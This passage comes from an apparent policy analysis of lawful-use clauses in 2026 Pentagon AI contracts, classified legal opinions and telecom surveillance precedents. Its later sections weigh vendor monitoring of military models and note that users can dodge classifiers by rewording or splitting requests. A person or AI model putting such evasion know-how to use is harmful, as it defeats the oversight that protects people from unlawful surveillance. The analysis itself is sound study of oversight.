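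She also worries about the word "intentionally". Suppose an analyst asks the model to find a foreign courier's contacts in a purchased dataset, and the answer names forty Americans. The department could say it meant to investigate the courier and learned about the Americans incidentally. Unless the contract defines domestic surveillance to include such foreseeable results, compliance may depend on how officials describe the task.

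In a post that Zvi reproduces, Brad Carson, a former general counsel of the Army, imagined how an evil Pentagon lawyer would get around the amendment. The lawyer would first say that "surveillance" has its technical meaning in FISA, roughly using a device to intercept communications, so analyzing purchased records is not surveillance. The lawyer would also say that "tracking" and "monitoring" imply persistence, so a single search for everyone who was on a certain street on a certain day would be neither. Finally, the lawyer would notice that the contract records what the department "understands" instead of directly stating what the clause prohibits.

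The argument from FISA's definition looks weak. The amendment expressly treats the use of purchased data as a possible means of surveillance, and those words would have no effect if analyzing purchased data could never count as surveillance. The Second Circuit used similar reasoning to reject the government's reading of "relevant". The argument about persistence is harder to dismiss, because the analyst in the phone-location case runs one search, although the records searched show where each phone was night after night.

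Carson thinks the amendment is an improvement if officials apply it in good faith, because it restricts something that current law allows. But if Zvi's sources are right, the Pentagon had refused only days earlier to give up the analysis of such data. Either it changed its mind, or it reads the new wording more narrowly than OpenAI does. Outsiders cannot tell which, because the department's reading of the clause could be in a classified memo.

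### Whether the contract fixes the law at signing

OpenAI says its contract refers to the laws and policies on surveillance and autonomous weapons "as they exist today", and that uses must therefore still meet those standards even if the government later relaxes them.

The published wording gives this claim limited support. It cites Directive 3000.09 with its date, January 25, 2023, which suggests the parties meant that version. But the years in "National Security Act of 1947" and "FISA of 1978" are parts of the names and don't identify the version in force in 2026, since Congress has amended both acts many times. The undated phrases "applicable law" and "applicable DoD directives" would ordinarily mean whatever applies when someone uses the system. Zvi reports that almost all the legal opinions he saw rejected OpenAI's interpretation, though he can see a case for it with the weapons directive.

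An unpublished clause could settle the matter. Tillipman says nobody can assess how the supposed freeze works without the full agreement. More of the agreement has come out since she wrote, but not the parts that would help. The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026) describes more than 400 pages of contract papers that the outlet obtained through a lawsuit. They include OpenAI's February 27 amendment, but the government completely blacked out its "System Oversight" section.

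Even if OpenAI is right, the contract might freeze only the text of the statutes and directives. That would protect OpenAI if Congress weakened FISA or the Pentagon rewrote its weapons directive. It would not protect against a new secret interpretation of the same text, which is how the government began collecting phone records in bulk under Section 215.

Alternatively, the contract might fix the law as the executive branch understood it on February 27. OpenAI would then have agreed to all the classified interpretations in force that day without having seen them. These would include the boat-strike opinion and, if officials were still relying on it, the interpretation of Section 702 that Wyden had warned about. The contract would protect OpenAI from later, more permissive opinions only if the company could tell that they came after signing. For that it would need at least a dated list of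 the opinions in force at signing, and there is no sign that anyone made one.

A freeze could also exclude later corrections. The FISC faulted the Section 702 program on March 17, eighteen days after OpenAI signed. If the contract used only the law as the government interpreted it in February, that ruling would not apply. OpenAI seems to have meant that the old rules are a minimum and that any stricter new rules also apply. The phrase "applicable law" supports this more sensible reading, but OpenAI still could not read the ruling.

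OpenAI could argue instead that the contract fixes the law as both sides openly understood it, without secret interpretations. Under the *Restatement (Second) of Contracts*, an influential summary of American contract law, one party's meaning prevails if it did not know that the other party meant something different, while the other party knew of the difference. That rule would weaken the position of a government that signed while privately holding a very different view of FISA. The government could answer that OpenAI knew classified interpretations exist. Mulligan, for example, is a former senior official of the Pentagon, the National Security Council and the Justice Department. The appeal to openly shared meaning is probably OpenAI's best argument, but OpenAI would have to persuade a court, and it could not make the argument without first learning that the secret interpretation existed.

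### Google and the other vendors

Google amended its Pentagon contract on April 27 to allow classified work, a company spokesperson confirmed in Bloomberg's *Google Signs Deal to Allow AI in Classified Military Work* (2026). Google has not published the wording, and the full details are classified, so most of what is publicly known comes from an anonymous source who spoke to The Information. According to Engadget's *Google and the Pentagon sign classified deal*, the contract allows "any lawful government purpose". The parties also agreed that the department should not use the models for domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons "without appropriate human oversight and control". The word "appropriate" leaves the same loophole that Anthropic's lawyers had objected to.

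Google's reported terms are more direct than OpenAI's about who interprets "lawful". Google has no right to veto a use, and it must adjust its safety settings when the government asks. OpenAI, by contrast, says it keeps "full discretion" over its safety stack, the classifiers and other controls that run around its models. Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* (2026) quotes Alex Turner, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, who criticized his employer for relying on "aspirational language with no legal restrictions". None of the published reports mentions a date as of which the law is fixed or a procedure for settling disagreements. If the reports are accurate, a disagreement would end with Google changing its filters.

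On May 1 the Pentagon announced agreements with eight companies to run their technology on classified networks: SpaceX (which owns xAI), OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle. The department described the permitted use as "lawful operational use" and released almost nothing else about the terms. Warren asked Hegseth whether all eight had agreed to the same language, and whether OpenAI's agreement still used the language of February 28. OpenAI's published clauses may therefore be out of date.

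The oversight section in OpenAI's February amendment may be unusual. The Intercept found no such section in the documents it received for Google and xAI, but this is weak evidence because the government had not yet handed over those companies' agreements for classified networks.

Competition makes it harder for any one vendor to insist on a say in interpretation. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told employees in March that he expected at least one rival, probably xAI, to offer the Pentagon whatever it wanted. Fortune (2026) observed that by late April, Google could tell its employees that other companies had also accepted the language and that refusing it might carry serious legal and business risks.

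### The clause for civilian agencies

The General Services Administration (GSA), which runs much of the government's shared purchasing, tried to extend the same approach to civilian agencies. Its *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) contains a March draft of a standard contract clause, GSAR 552.239-7001, that would have given the government an irrevocable license to use an AI system "for any lawful Government purpose" during the contract. The clause would have barred the system from refusing a task on the basis of the vendor's "discretionary policies" and would have overridden any conflicting vendor terms.

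The draft implied a distinction between refusing on principle and refusing because a request is illegal. A vendor could have argued that obeying the law is not a discretionary policy. But GSA proposed no way to decide which kind a given refusal was, and an agency with a classified opinion in its favor would naturally see a legal objection as a mistaken policy choice.

After industry objected, GSA published a much narrower version of the clause on June 17. The government's license would now cover only the purposes and scope of work in the particular contract or order, according to the law firm Crowell's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026). *GSA Seeks Comment on Updated AI Contract Clause* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley, explains that the new version drops the rule against refusals but would still take precedence over conflicting vendor terms.

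A vendor has signed the scope of work and can read it, so it can object to a use outside that scope without taking a view on surveillance law. For example, it could object if an agency bought a model to answer questions about benefits and then used it to match phones to homes. The vendor would still need to find out about the use, and an agency could write a scope so broad that it excludes nothing.

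The revision also requires the government to give a vendor written notice and a chance to fix problems before charging it certain costs for a failed contract. That protection applies to the clause's rules on truthful and neutral output, so it would not help a vendor who thought a use was unlawful.

GSA has not adopted the clause, as far as the public record shows in early December 2026. It presented the June text, in *General Services Acquisition Regulation; Acquisition of Information and Communication Technology* (2026), as a draft for comment before a "deviation and/or formal rulemaking". A deviation would let the agency start using the clause without a full rulemaking. Comments closed on August 3. That day PSC, a trade association for government contractors, welcomed the narrower license but asked for further changes, including a phased timetable (summarized in PSC, 2026).

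### What a vendor can do if it disagrees

The remedies depend on the type of contract. Most federal purchases follow the Federal Acquisition Regulation, the government's main contracting rules. A contractor under those rules that disagrees with the government typically has to keep performing and bring a claim under the Contract Disputes Act. Tillipman notes that the decision can come months or years later and that the remedy is usually money. Money is a poor remedy here because a vendor whose model helped with an unlawful search has usually been paid in full, and the people whose homes the analyst identified are not parties to the contract.

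The Pentagon's AI deals probably follow a different model. *Other Transaction Agreement HQ08832590012*, an entry in HigherGov's public contract database, lists OpenAI's 2025 prototype award as an other-transaction agreement, a flexible type of deal outside the ordinary contracting rules. OpenAI's February document amends that award. The Contract Disputes Act does not cover such agreements, so the parties' rights to object, suspend service or terminate depend on what they negotiated.

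In principle, a vendor could benefit from asking for the right to pause a disputed use until an independent lawyer with a security clearance had reviewed it. But OpenAI negotiated its deal in about two days, while a competitor faced expulsion from government work for asking for too much. OpenAI has published nothing that describes such a procedure, although the redacted section could contain one.

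A developer may also have no direct contract with the government for the use in question. Claude reached classified networks through Palantir, a defense software company. In such an arrangement, the developer's rights may come from its commercial agreement with the intermediary, while the government makes its promises to that intermediary.

OpenAI says that it could terminate the contract if the government violated the terms, "as with any contract". It would first have to discover the use and then show that it was a violation. The department could reply that its lawyers had approved the use, and if that approval was a classified opinion, OpenAI might be unable to read the document that defeated its claim. By then the use would already have happened, and termination would also withdraw the model from every lawful user.

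The government might not accept termination either. When Hegseth expelled Anthropic, he said the company would keep providing its services for up to six months. Tillipman cites a *Washington Post* report that, if Anthropic told the military to stop using Claude, the administration would use "government powers" to keep the technology until it had a replacement. The White House's later directive, NSPM-11, would also weigh against a vendor that tried to cut off service.

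Going to court might not settle whether a use was lawful. In *General Dynamics v. United States* (2011), two contractors argued that the Navy had withheld stealth technology they needed to build an aircraft. The government said the evidence was a state secret. The Supreme Court declined to resolve the claim and left both sides where they had stood before the lawsuit. A court could do the same if a vendor disputed a classified interpretation of the law.

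OpenAI's remaining option is to block the request with its safety stack. Tillipman thinks this may be the most meaningful protection in the deal, since it can work before the harm occurs. But she asks which term prevails if the safety stack blocks something that the lawful-use clause permits, and the published text does not specify. Altman has described the company's role inconsistently. According to Zvi, he has said both that OpenAI does not decide what the law allows and that it would refuse unconstitutional orders even if the department considered them lawful. Refusing such orders would require OpenAI to form its own view of the Constitution.

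### The case for leaving interpretation to the government

Hegseth said that Anthropic wanted "veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military", and that such decisions belong to the president and the American people, not to "unelected tech executives". There is a serious argument behind the rhetoric. Voters can replace a president, and Congress can change a statute or defund a program, but nobody elected Amodei or Altman, and a company has commercial reasons to read the law strictly or loosely. Some critics of the military contracts share this concern. Heidy Khlaaf, a former OpenAI safety engineer who is now chief scientist at the AI Now Institute, told Biddle that she was worried to see private corporations making wartime determinations that are "ultimately state obligations".

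There is also a practical case against letting each vendor decide what is lawful. Eight vendors are on classified networks, and their legal departments could interpret FISA differently, so the same search could be allowed on one model and forbidden on another. Officers would have to plan around these differences. Officers also have access to facts and legal opinions that vendors lack, so a vendor's independent reading will sometimes be wrong.

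Michael gave a more specific reason in the Anthropic lawsuit. He said Anthropic's leaders told the Pentagon at a meeting on December 4, 2025, that it would have to call them in real time for an exception to one of their two restrictions. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any role in operational decisions beyond its usage policies, and Amodei had repeatedly offered to help the military move to another vendor. Even so, a commander can reasonably refuse to depend on a phone call to a company during an operation, because even an occasional call for an exception would be a burden in combat.

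These points justify denying a company the final decision, but they do not establish that the department that wants to carry out the operation should make it. Courts and Congress are public institutions too, and Tillipman concludes that they should answer these questions, because procurement contracts were never designed to. A lawful-use clause does not prevent courts or Congress from doing so, but in practice the department acts on its own interpretation first, and a classified interpretation may never reach a court.

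Congress is in a better position than the courts because some members can read classified opinions, but it has had less success getting the contracts. Warren wrote to Hegseth in March and again in July, asking for the full text of all eight agreements and any changes the companies had proposed. She said in her second letter that the department had told Congress nothing about the substance of the agreements except that they allowed lawful operational use on classified systems.

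## What a vendor can check about classified use of its product

Phone and internet companies faced this problem decades before AI vendors did. Intelligence agencies often need a company's help to tap its network, and the company usually cannot read the legal analysis behind the request. Congress let companies rely on a certification, in which an official states in writing that a request is lawful without giving the legal reasoning.

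### What a certification tells a company

Under the current text of 18 U.S.C. 2511, *Interception and disclosure of wire, oral, or electronic communications prohibited* (2023), a company may help with wiretapping or electronic surveillance if it has either a court order or a certification from the attorney general or certain other officials. The official must certify in writing that the law requires no warrant or court order, that "all statutory requirements have been met", and that the government requires the help. The official must also describe the help and set a period for it. Congress created this procedure in the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, *Public Law 95-511* (1978).

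The official does not have to give reasons, so a company has to trust the legal conclusion. It can check the signature, the dates and whether the agency is asking for more than the certification covers. Since 2008, an official who relies on a statute to collect foreign intelligence has had to name the provision. This is a modest improvement, because an official could have truthfully named Section 215 without revealing how the government interpreted "relevant", and one who relies on the president's constitutional powers has no statutory provision to name.

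In return, the company is immune from lawsuits over help it gives in accordance with the certification. It must also keep the surveillance secret, and it is liable for damages for any disclosure the law doesn't compel.

It seems fair for the official who can read the law to vouch that a request is lawful, and for the company not to be liable if the official is wrong. This immunity removes the company's legal risk, but the company still doesn't know the rule. It does know a good deal about the facts, because it can see which lines or records the agency wants. It can also refuse the request until it gets the right document.

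A lawful-use clause gives a vendor less than a certification does. Someone has to sign a certification, and it covers specified help over a fixed period. OpenAI's published terms permit "all lawful purposes" at once, and none requires an official to sign for a particular use. The immunity in section 2511 may not extend to AI vendors either. It protects communications companies and "other persons" who help the government intercept communications or conduct electronic surveillance. An analyst who matches purchased location records to people's homes is probably doing neither, so a vendor whose model did the matching could not count on that protection.

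### How phone companies answered after 2001

The *NSA IG Report*, the inspector general's draft history that Snowden leaked, describes how the NSA recruited unnamed companies for Stellar Wind. Three companies could give the agency access to about 81 percent of international calls into and out of the United States. NSA staff approached cleared officials at each in October 2001 and told them that participation was voluntary. All three companies agreed, and they began collecting once the NSA had confirmed that formal letters were on the way.

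Michael Hayden, the NSA's director, signed the first letters on October 16. He wrote that the president had authorized the assistance under Article II of the Constitution, which sets out the president's powers, with the legal concurrence of the attorney general. By the end of 2006, the NSA had sent 147 such letters to five companies. One internet provider had nobody cleared to store its letters, so the NSA kept them.

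Hayden's letters do not appear to have been valid certifications, because Section 2511 does not allow the director of the NSA to sign one. The three main companies received certifications that used the statute's wording on January 24, 2006, more than four years after they started helping and a month after *The New York Times* revealed the wiretapping. The attorney general assured the companies in these certifications that no warrant "was or is required", which covered the past as well as the future.

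Some companies had asked for more than Hayden's assurance. In June 2003 the general counsel of one of the original three asked the attorney general for a written opinion that addressed the program's legality and for an order to comply. The attorney general replied in August that the request was a lawful exercise of the president's authority and directed the company to comply. An internet company asked for a certification from the attorney general in 2002 and eventually decided not to take part because it was concerned about liability. At another company, the general counsel wanted to consult an outside lawyer. The NSA decided that the company's help was not worth the risk of telling one more person and dropped the partnership.

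After the Justice Department refused to certify the program in March 2004, the NSA's March 12 letters to the companies attributed the legal approval to the White House counsel instead of the attorney general. The White House counsel cannot sign a certification under Section 2511, so a company that had insisted on the statutory form would have had a reason to stop. The three main companies kept supplying the content of calls until January 2007.

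An assurance is useful as evidence only if the official would withhold it when the legal basis is bad. The Justice Department did eventually withhold its assurance, which supports requiring a particular official's signature. But the attorney general had already approved the program for more than two years, relying on memos that his own department came to regard as seriously flawed. During that time, a company with a valid certification would have had no sign of the problem.

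### Why Qwest refused

Qwest, a phone company with 15 million customers, refused the NSA's request for customers' phone records. A lawyer for Joseph Nacchio, its former chief executive, said the government made the request in the fall of 2001 (Associated Press, in The Washington Times, 2006). The government had neither a warrant nor approval from the FISC, and Nacchio concluded that handing over the records would violate the privacy requirements of the Telecommunications Act.

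*USA Today* reported that Qwest's lawyers had asked the NSA to take its proposal to the FISC. One of the newspaper's sources, quoted in The Salt Lake Tribune, said the agency declined because the court "might not agree with them". The NSA also rejected a suggestion that it get a letter from the attorney general's office, for similar reasons, according to another part of the report reproduced by Daily Kos. If this is accurate, the NSA knew that the executive branch's reading of the law might not survive review, even by a court that would hear only from the government.

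The story has some weaknesses. When Nacchio later faced criminal charges, the Los Angeles Times' *Pre-9/11 wiretap bid is alleged* reported his claim that the NSA made its proposal on February 27, 2001, months before the attacks that supposedly prompted the program. The NSA's draft history lists no refusal in 2001. But *USA Today* had a second source for the agency's reluctance to go to court.

Qwest reached its decision by applying the published statute to facts it already had, so it did not need to read a secret memo. It had the request, knew whose records the NSA wanted, and could see that nobody had produced a court order. It could act on its conclusion because the records were on its own computers and it had not promised to supply them for any lawful purpose. An AI vendor that applied the published law in the same way might breach its contract.

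Companies also gained some influence once the program was public. According to the NSA's general counsel, the government sought a FISC order for the bulk phone records in 2006 because a provider had become uneasy about handing them over on the president's authority alone and preferred to be compelled by a court. OLC had already found the existing arrangement legally supportable. The FISC issued the order after hearing only from the government.

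### Hepting and the immunity of 2008

In January 2006 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, sued AT&T on behalf of the company's customers in *Hepting v. AT&T*. Mark Klein, a retired AT&T technician, supplied evidence about a locked room in San Francisco where the company allegedly copied internet traffic for the NSA. The government intervened and argued that the case had to end because its whole subject was a state secret. In July 2006 Judge Vaughn Walker refused to dismiss the case, partly because the government had already acknowledged some of the surveillance. The government and AT&T appealed.

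According to the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978 Amendments Act of 2007* (2007), more than forty suits over the program had reached the same federal trial court by October 2007, together seeking hundreds of billions of dollars. Section 2511 should have protected any company with a valid certification, but the government claimed that whether a particular company had helped was a state secret. A company could not use its certification as a defense without revealing that secret, and a company that had refused to help could not prove it.

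The committee proposed retroactive immunity for the companies. Its members had read the letters and thought the companies had relied on them in good faith, given the circumstances after September 11. The committee took no position on whether the program was legal. Despite repeated requests, it had not seen the president's authorizations and the Justice Department's opinions until October 9, seventeen days before it issued its report.

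Congress enacted a version of the proposal in July 2008. The attorney general could now end a suit by certifying to the court, in secret if necessary, that the company had received a written request describing the activity as authorized by the president and "determined to be lawful". The judge could check whether substantial evidence supported the certification, but the outcome no longer depended on whether the government had been right about the law. Walker dismissed *Hepting* and the related suits in June 2009, and an appeals court upheld the immunity in 2011. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 2012, and no court ever ruled on whether AT&T's help had been lawful.

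The committee worried that companies would stop cooperating with lawful requests if they had to fight lawsuits of this size. It also recognized that companies have an "unparalleled ability" to insist on proper documents before they help, and it limited the immunity to past conduct so that they would keep insisting. That limit is sensible, but a company that had accepted the wrong kind of letter was still better off than it would have been under the 1978 statute.

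It would have been harsh to bankrupt a company for failing to check something the government would not let it check. But the immunity closed off one of the few ways for an ordinary court to hear both sides on Stellar Wind. Congress may also protect an AI vendor that trusted the government, but AT&T waited more than three years for its dismissal and needed a special act of Congress to get it.

### What Yahoo's lawyers could not read

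Yahoo got further than any phone company is known to have at the time, because it took its objections to judges who could read the classified material. The Protect America Act of August 2007 let the attorney general and the director of national intelligence order companies to help with surveillance of people reasonably believed to be abroad. Yahoo refused to obey its orders, called directives, and the government asked the FISC that November to compel it to comply. Yahoo argued that the directives violated both the act and its customers' Fourth Amendment rights.

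In December 2007 the government gave the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court a classified appendix containing the certifications and procedures for the surveillance. It then changed them without properly telling the court. *In re Directives to Yahoo!, Inc* (2014), the court's April 2008 opinion, which the government released six years later, criticizes these "missteps". When the government filed an updated appendix in February 2008, Yahoo asked for a copy with everything above its lawyers' clearance level removed. The court did not order the government to provide one, because the statute did not require it.

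The government had argued that it did not have to show Yahoo any classified material. In a brief quoted by emptywheel (2016), a blog on surveillance and national security law, it claimed an "unqualified right" to have the court review a classified submission without showing it to the other side.

On April 25, 2008, the court ruled that Yahoo could raise its customers' rights but that the directives were lawful. On May 9 it refused to suspend its order while Yahoo appealed, and the government asked it to hold the company in contempt. Yahoo filed a compliance report five days later. The documents listed by the Office of the Director of National Intelligence suggest that Yahoo had to prepare its appeal using a redacted copy of the ruling. The unredacted version is in an appendix that only the judges and the government could see, along with a January 2008 FISC opinion on a certification.

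Yahoo complained in its appeal that the lower court had not held a hearing, which might have contributed to a misunderstanding of how mistaken targeting could affect Americans. The appeals court heard argument but ruled against the company in August. It relied in part on procedures for choosing targets, which it thought served a similar purpose to the requirement that a warrant be specific. Those procedures were in the secret appendix, though the judges noted, in a passage quoted by emptywheel, that the government's brief also described them, "albeit with greater generality". Yahoo's lawyers therefore had to challenge the surveillance as unreasonable without reading the procedures the court relied on.

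The public did not learn which company had brought the case until June 2013, when the appeals court allowed the company's lawyer, Marc Zwillinger, to acknowledge his role, according to his firm ZwillGen's *FISA Court of Review Issues Unsealing Order* (2013). Until then, other companies could not tell who had objected or ask how the case had gone.

Even so, an independent court read the secret material and ruled on Yahoo's objections before the company complied. None of the published lawful-use terms gives an AI vendor a comparable route. Yahoo also knew what the government wanted because it had to carry out the surveillance on its own systems, while an AI vendor may not know what the government wants its product to do.

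### What Anthropic can see

The best evidence on this point comes from Anthropic's lawsuit. On August 27, 2026, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found the government's sanctions against the company unlawful. Its order describes what Anthropic can see and control after it delivers a model. The government did not dispute these facts.

The Pentagon has used Claude Gov, a version of Claude for national security customers, since March 2025. After Anthropic supplies the model to the Pentagon or one of its contractors, it cannot view the Pentagon's prompts or access, alter or shut down the model. The model does not change on its own, and Anthropic cannot patch it the way a company patches ordinary software. To change its behavior, Anthropic has to train a new model, which the Pentagon and outside cloud companies test before anyone uses it.

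Claude Gov has a monitor that records a risk score for each prompt, but Anthropic does not receive the scores, and the monitor cannot block an answer. The commercial version of Claude has safeguards that can detect harmful activity as it happens and sometimes intervene. On Claude Gov, the usage policy is a "purely contractual limit", as the court put it, because Anthropic has no technical means of enforcing it.

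Anthropic had good reason to emphasize all this, because the Pentagon had justified its supply chain designation partly by suggesting that the company could disable or alter Claude during an operation. Anthropic's account is fairly reliable, since the government had access to the deployed systems and an interest in disproving the account, yet offered no evidence against it. But the same facts that cleared Anthropic of being a sabotage risk also mean that it could not have enforced its own two prohibitions, let alone a lawful-use clause.

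*The Intercept* recounts that Bloomberg News asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, whether the company's tools had been used in an American airstrike that killed 120 Iranian schoolchildren on the first day of the war with Iran. He said he did not know. *The Wall Street Journal* had reported in March that the military command for the region used Anthropic's models in the bombing campaign, including to identify targets.

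Without access to prompts, a vendor has to rely on customers and partners to learn how its product is used. This works much better for mistaken refusals than for unlawful help. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention used the commercial version of Claude, which refused some of the agency's prompts. Anthropic heard about the problem and worked with the agency and its partners to fix it. But an analyst who gets help with an unlawful request has no reason to complain, so the vendor doesn't find out. Over time, a vendor that corrects its model in response to complaints will probably make it more permissive, whatever the law requires.

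Asking questions can also hurt a vendor. According to the Pentagon, an Anthropic executive questioned Claude's use in a military operation while talking to another company that supplied software for the operation. The record does not show whether the executive was worried about the law, ethics or Claude's ability to do the job. Anthropic took no action to stop the use, and Amodei told the department that the company did not object. Even so, Emil Michael cited the conversation in his memo as evidence that Anthropic had become a security risk. The court rejected that conclusion, but other vendors could reasonably worry about what would happen if they asked.

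### What OpenAI claims it can check

OpenAI says its arrangement avoids this problem by letting it "independently verify" that nobody crosses its red lines against mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons and high-stakes automated decisions. Its models run only in the cloud, not on drones or other devices in the field, and OpenAI operates the safety stack. Its classifiers score requests or answers for signs of forbidden activity, and OpenAI can update them as it learns of new kinds of misuse. It also promises that cleared OpenAI engineers will help the government and that cleared safety researchers will be "in the loop".

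If that description is accurate, OpenAI has much more control than Anthropic had. That control would depend on who operates the monitoring and who receives its results, not on cloud deployment alone. Cloud companies were involved in deploying Claude Gov too, and Anthropic still could not see the prompts or the risk scores. OpenAI has not said publicly whether its classifiers' alerts reach its own staff, how much of a flagged request those staff may read, or whether they can discuss it with colleagues outside the classified system.

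Suppose OpenAI's cleared staff do receive the alerts. In the phone-location case, a classifier would have a good chance of flagging a request to match phones to named Americans. It would be less likely to flag anything if the analyst asked the model only to find where each device spent the night, then looked up the residents in an ordinary database. The model would have done the hardest part of the work without being given a name. Monitoring can catch violations that its designers anticipated, but a lack of alerts does not prove that no violations occurred, so "verify" seems too strong.

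The claim is also about red lines, whereas the contract permits all lawful purposes. An alert might show OpenAI that an analyst had processed Americans' location records, but not whether an approved exception applied or how government lawyers interpreted the contract's ban on surveillance. OpenAI would have more facts than Anthropic but the same difficulty knowing how the rule applied.

According to contract papers that The Intercept obtained, agreements signed in July 2025 allowed OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI to receive briefings on military missions and threats, and data for testing models on military tasks. The companies were also to brief the Pentagon, sometimes in classified settings, and take part in simulated exercises. Vendors therefore know more about the military's general plans for their products than a seller of office software would. But they cannot learn from a mission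 briefing what an analyst asked the model on a particular day.

OpenAI's amendment of February 27 confirms that its engineers will work inside the military. They may go to "warfighting support settings", including the combatant commands that run operations in each region. In the released text, their task is to help government employees set up and use the system, which is a different job from checking whether the use is lawful. An engineer who depends on the unit's cooperation may be reluctant to do both, but could still notice things that no classifier would, such as where a dataset came from or what a commander wanted it for. The redacted oversight section may give these engineers or the safety researchers a role in checking uses.

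Sophia Goodfriend, a Cambridge researcher who studies military uses of data and machine learning, told the outlet that the contracts cast doubt on the limits the companies say they have placed on the Pentagon. She based this on how closely the companies' staff work with the military. That closeness could strengthen or weaken the limits, because a vendor with staff on site is better placed to discover a violation but also more invested in the customer's success. OpenAI's spokesman, Nate Evans, said that its tools refuse uses that cross the company's red lines and that the signed agreement contains the same restrictions.

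OpenAI described its system in an announcement defending a controversial deal, whereas Anthropic gave its account in a lawsuit, where its opponent could have contradicted it. OpenAI may well be right about what its system can do, but outsiders have less reason to rely on its account than on Anthropic's until someone independent has examined the deployment.

The Miami Herald reported that hundreds of Google employees urged their chief executive to reject classified work, writing that harmful uses could occur without their knowledge. Google has not said publicly what it can monitor under its classified contract.

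### Why a clearance is not enough

A vendor can't solve the problem just by hiring people with security clearances, because a clearance makes a person eligible to receive classified information but doesn't entitle them to any particular document. This limit applies to Anthropic, which the Pentagon vetted for 18 months before giving it a Top Secret facility clearance, which allows a company to support classified projects. It also applies to OpenAI, which promises cleared staff.

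Under Executive Order 13526, the main presidential order on classified information, a person also has to sign a nondisclosure agreement and have a "need to know". An executive branch official decides whether the person needs specific information to carry out or assist with a government task. An engineer may need a classified dataset to fix a model that misreads it. The agency could easily conclude that the engineer does not need the legal opinion on how the government may use that dataset. This is reasonable from the agency's point of view, because its own lawyers have already decided that the use is lawful.

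Stellar Wind shows how tightly officials can restrict knowledge of a classified program. The NSA Inspector General counted 3,033 people who received clearance for it. Until 2005, some of them were cleared only to know that the program existed, while others could see information about its targets if they "must know" it. People who changed jobs did not automatically keep their clearance. Hayden needed the White House's permission to clear a company's outside lawyers, and the NSA's own inspector general did not get access until August 2002.

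None of this gave the people running the program access to the law. Some NSA staff unknowingly violated the president's authorization because the vice president's counsel would not let them read its terms. In early 2003 the inspector general's office discovered violations that staff had not reported because none of the officials responsible for oversight had the clearance to read the report. The NSA solved part of the problem that March by giving key staff a letter that set out what they were authorized to do, but not the legal justification for the program.

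Even a person with the right clearance and a use for an OLC opinion may need separate permission to read it, as with the boat-strike opinion. If a vendor's employee obtained that permission, the employee still could not describe the opinion to executives or company lawyers who lacked access to it. If the employee thought the opinion was wrong, or that it did not cover what the analysts were doing, the company might have to decide, without hearing why, whether to suspend a military customer. Engineers also could not put the opinion into a model that uncleared people use. For access to be useful, the vendor would need a cleared lawyer with authority to act for the company, and the government would have to let that lawyer read the opinion.

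### How the deployments compare

How a vendor deploys its model greatly affects what it can learn about the model's use and its ability to stop that use, but has almost no effect on whether the vendor knows a classified interpretation of the law. Moving from a delivered model to a monitored cloud service would therefore help much more with a secret operation under a public rule than with a secret rule.

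Developers can check the least about the use of open-weight models, because they release the files that make the models work and anyone can run a copy. Reflection, which DW describes as a maker of open-source AI, is among the companies with Pentagon agreements for classified networks. If the Pentagon runs its own copy of an open-weight model, the developer has no more contact with it than with any other user's copy. The same is nearly true of Claude Gov. In both cases, the developer still influences the model mainly through the training it did before delivery, and a customer that has the files can change even that by retraining the model.

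The table applies the three conditions to the vendor, with a phone company for comparison.

| Arrangement | Does the company know the rule? | Does it know the facts? | Can it stop or refuse? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phone company with a certification | Published law, plus an official's assurance | Partly: it knows which lines or records the government wants | Yes, unless a court orders it to help |
| Ordinary commercial AI service, such as commercial Claude | Published law only | Partly: its safeguards can detect some harmful activity | Yes, in some cases as the activity happens |
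| Model delivered to the government or a contractor, such as Claude Gov | Published law only | No: it cannot see prompts or risk scores | Not after delivery, apart from refusals already trained into the model |
| Cloud service with the vendor's own classifiers and cleared staff, as OpenAI describes its deployment | Published law, plus any opinion the government lets its staff read | Partly: what the classifiers flag and what its engineers learn on site | Technically yes, but the published terms leave open whether it may block a lawful use |
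| Classified service whose filters the government can have changed, as reported for Google | Published law only, as far as the public knows | Unknown | Weakly: it has no veto and must adjust its filters on request |
| Open-weight model that the government runs itself | Published law only | No | Not after release, apart from trained refusals that the government can remove |

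## What a model can judge about the legality of a request

When a vendor cannot see how an agency uses its product, the model is the only thing the vendor made that is involved in every request. On a deployment like Claude Gov, where the monitor cannot block an answer, only the model can refuse a request. How much the model can help honor a lawful-use clause depends on what it can infer from the request.

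### The phone-location request as the model sees it

The analyst's prompt contains an instruction and a table of device numbers, coordinates and times. The agency may have added a system prompt, which is text the model receives with every request. This text might state that all users are authorized analysts and that lawyers have approved their work. The model cannot check either statement, and it would receive the same system prompt if the request came from someone using a stolen password.

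The model can probably describe the published law fairly well. It can cite *Carpenter* and the FBI's public defense of its purchases, and it could write a competent memo on both sides of the question. But its training data ends at a fixed date, and it may not be able to search for newer material. On a classified network, it can search only what the agency has loaded there, so it could miss even a published ruling.

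The model has no information about who is asking, why the analyst wants the names, or what the classified opinion permits. To identify the user, the agency could have its login system attach the user's verified role to each request. Purpose is harder to establish, because an analyst looking for a foreign courier and an analyst looking for a journalist's sources could submit the same table with the same instruction. A case number would help only if somebody compared the search with the case. To give the model the opinion, the agency would have to put it on a system that many analysts use, and agencies have kept such opinions from most of their own staff.

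In this position the model can comply, ask a question, refuse, or report the request to someone. It could ask whether the agency bought the records or compelled a company to produce them, because the legality of the request may depend on that. The model could not verify the answer either, but an analyst who lied in writing to a system that keeps logs would take a risk that merely submitting a table does not carry.

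A refusal stops only that attempt, because the analyst can reword the request, divide it into steps that look innocent, or try another vendor's model on the same network. To report the request, the model needs someone to report it to. Anthropic does not receive Claude Gov's risk scores, and the deployment has no channel through which the model could alert the company. The agency's lawyers may have read the opinion, but they may also be relying on it. An inspector general is more independent, though the NSA's did not get access to Stellar Wind until ten months after the program began.

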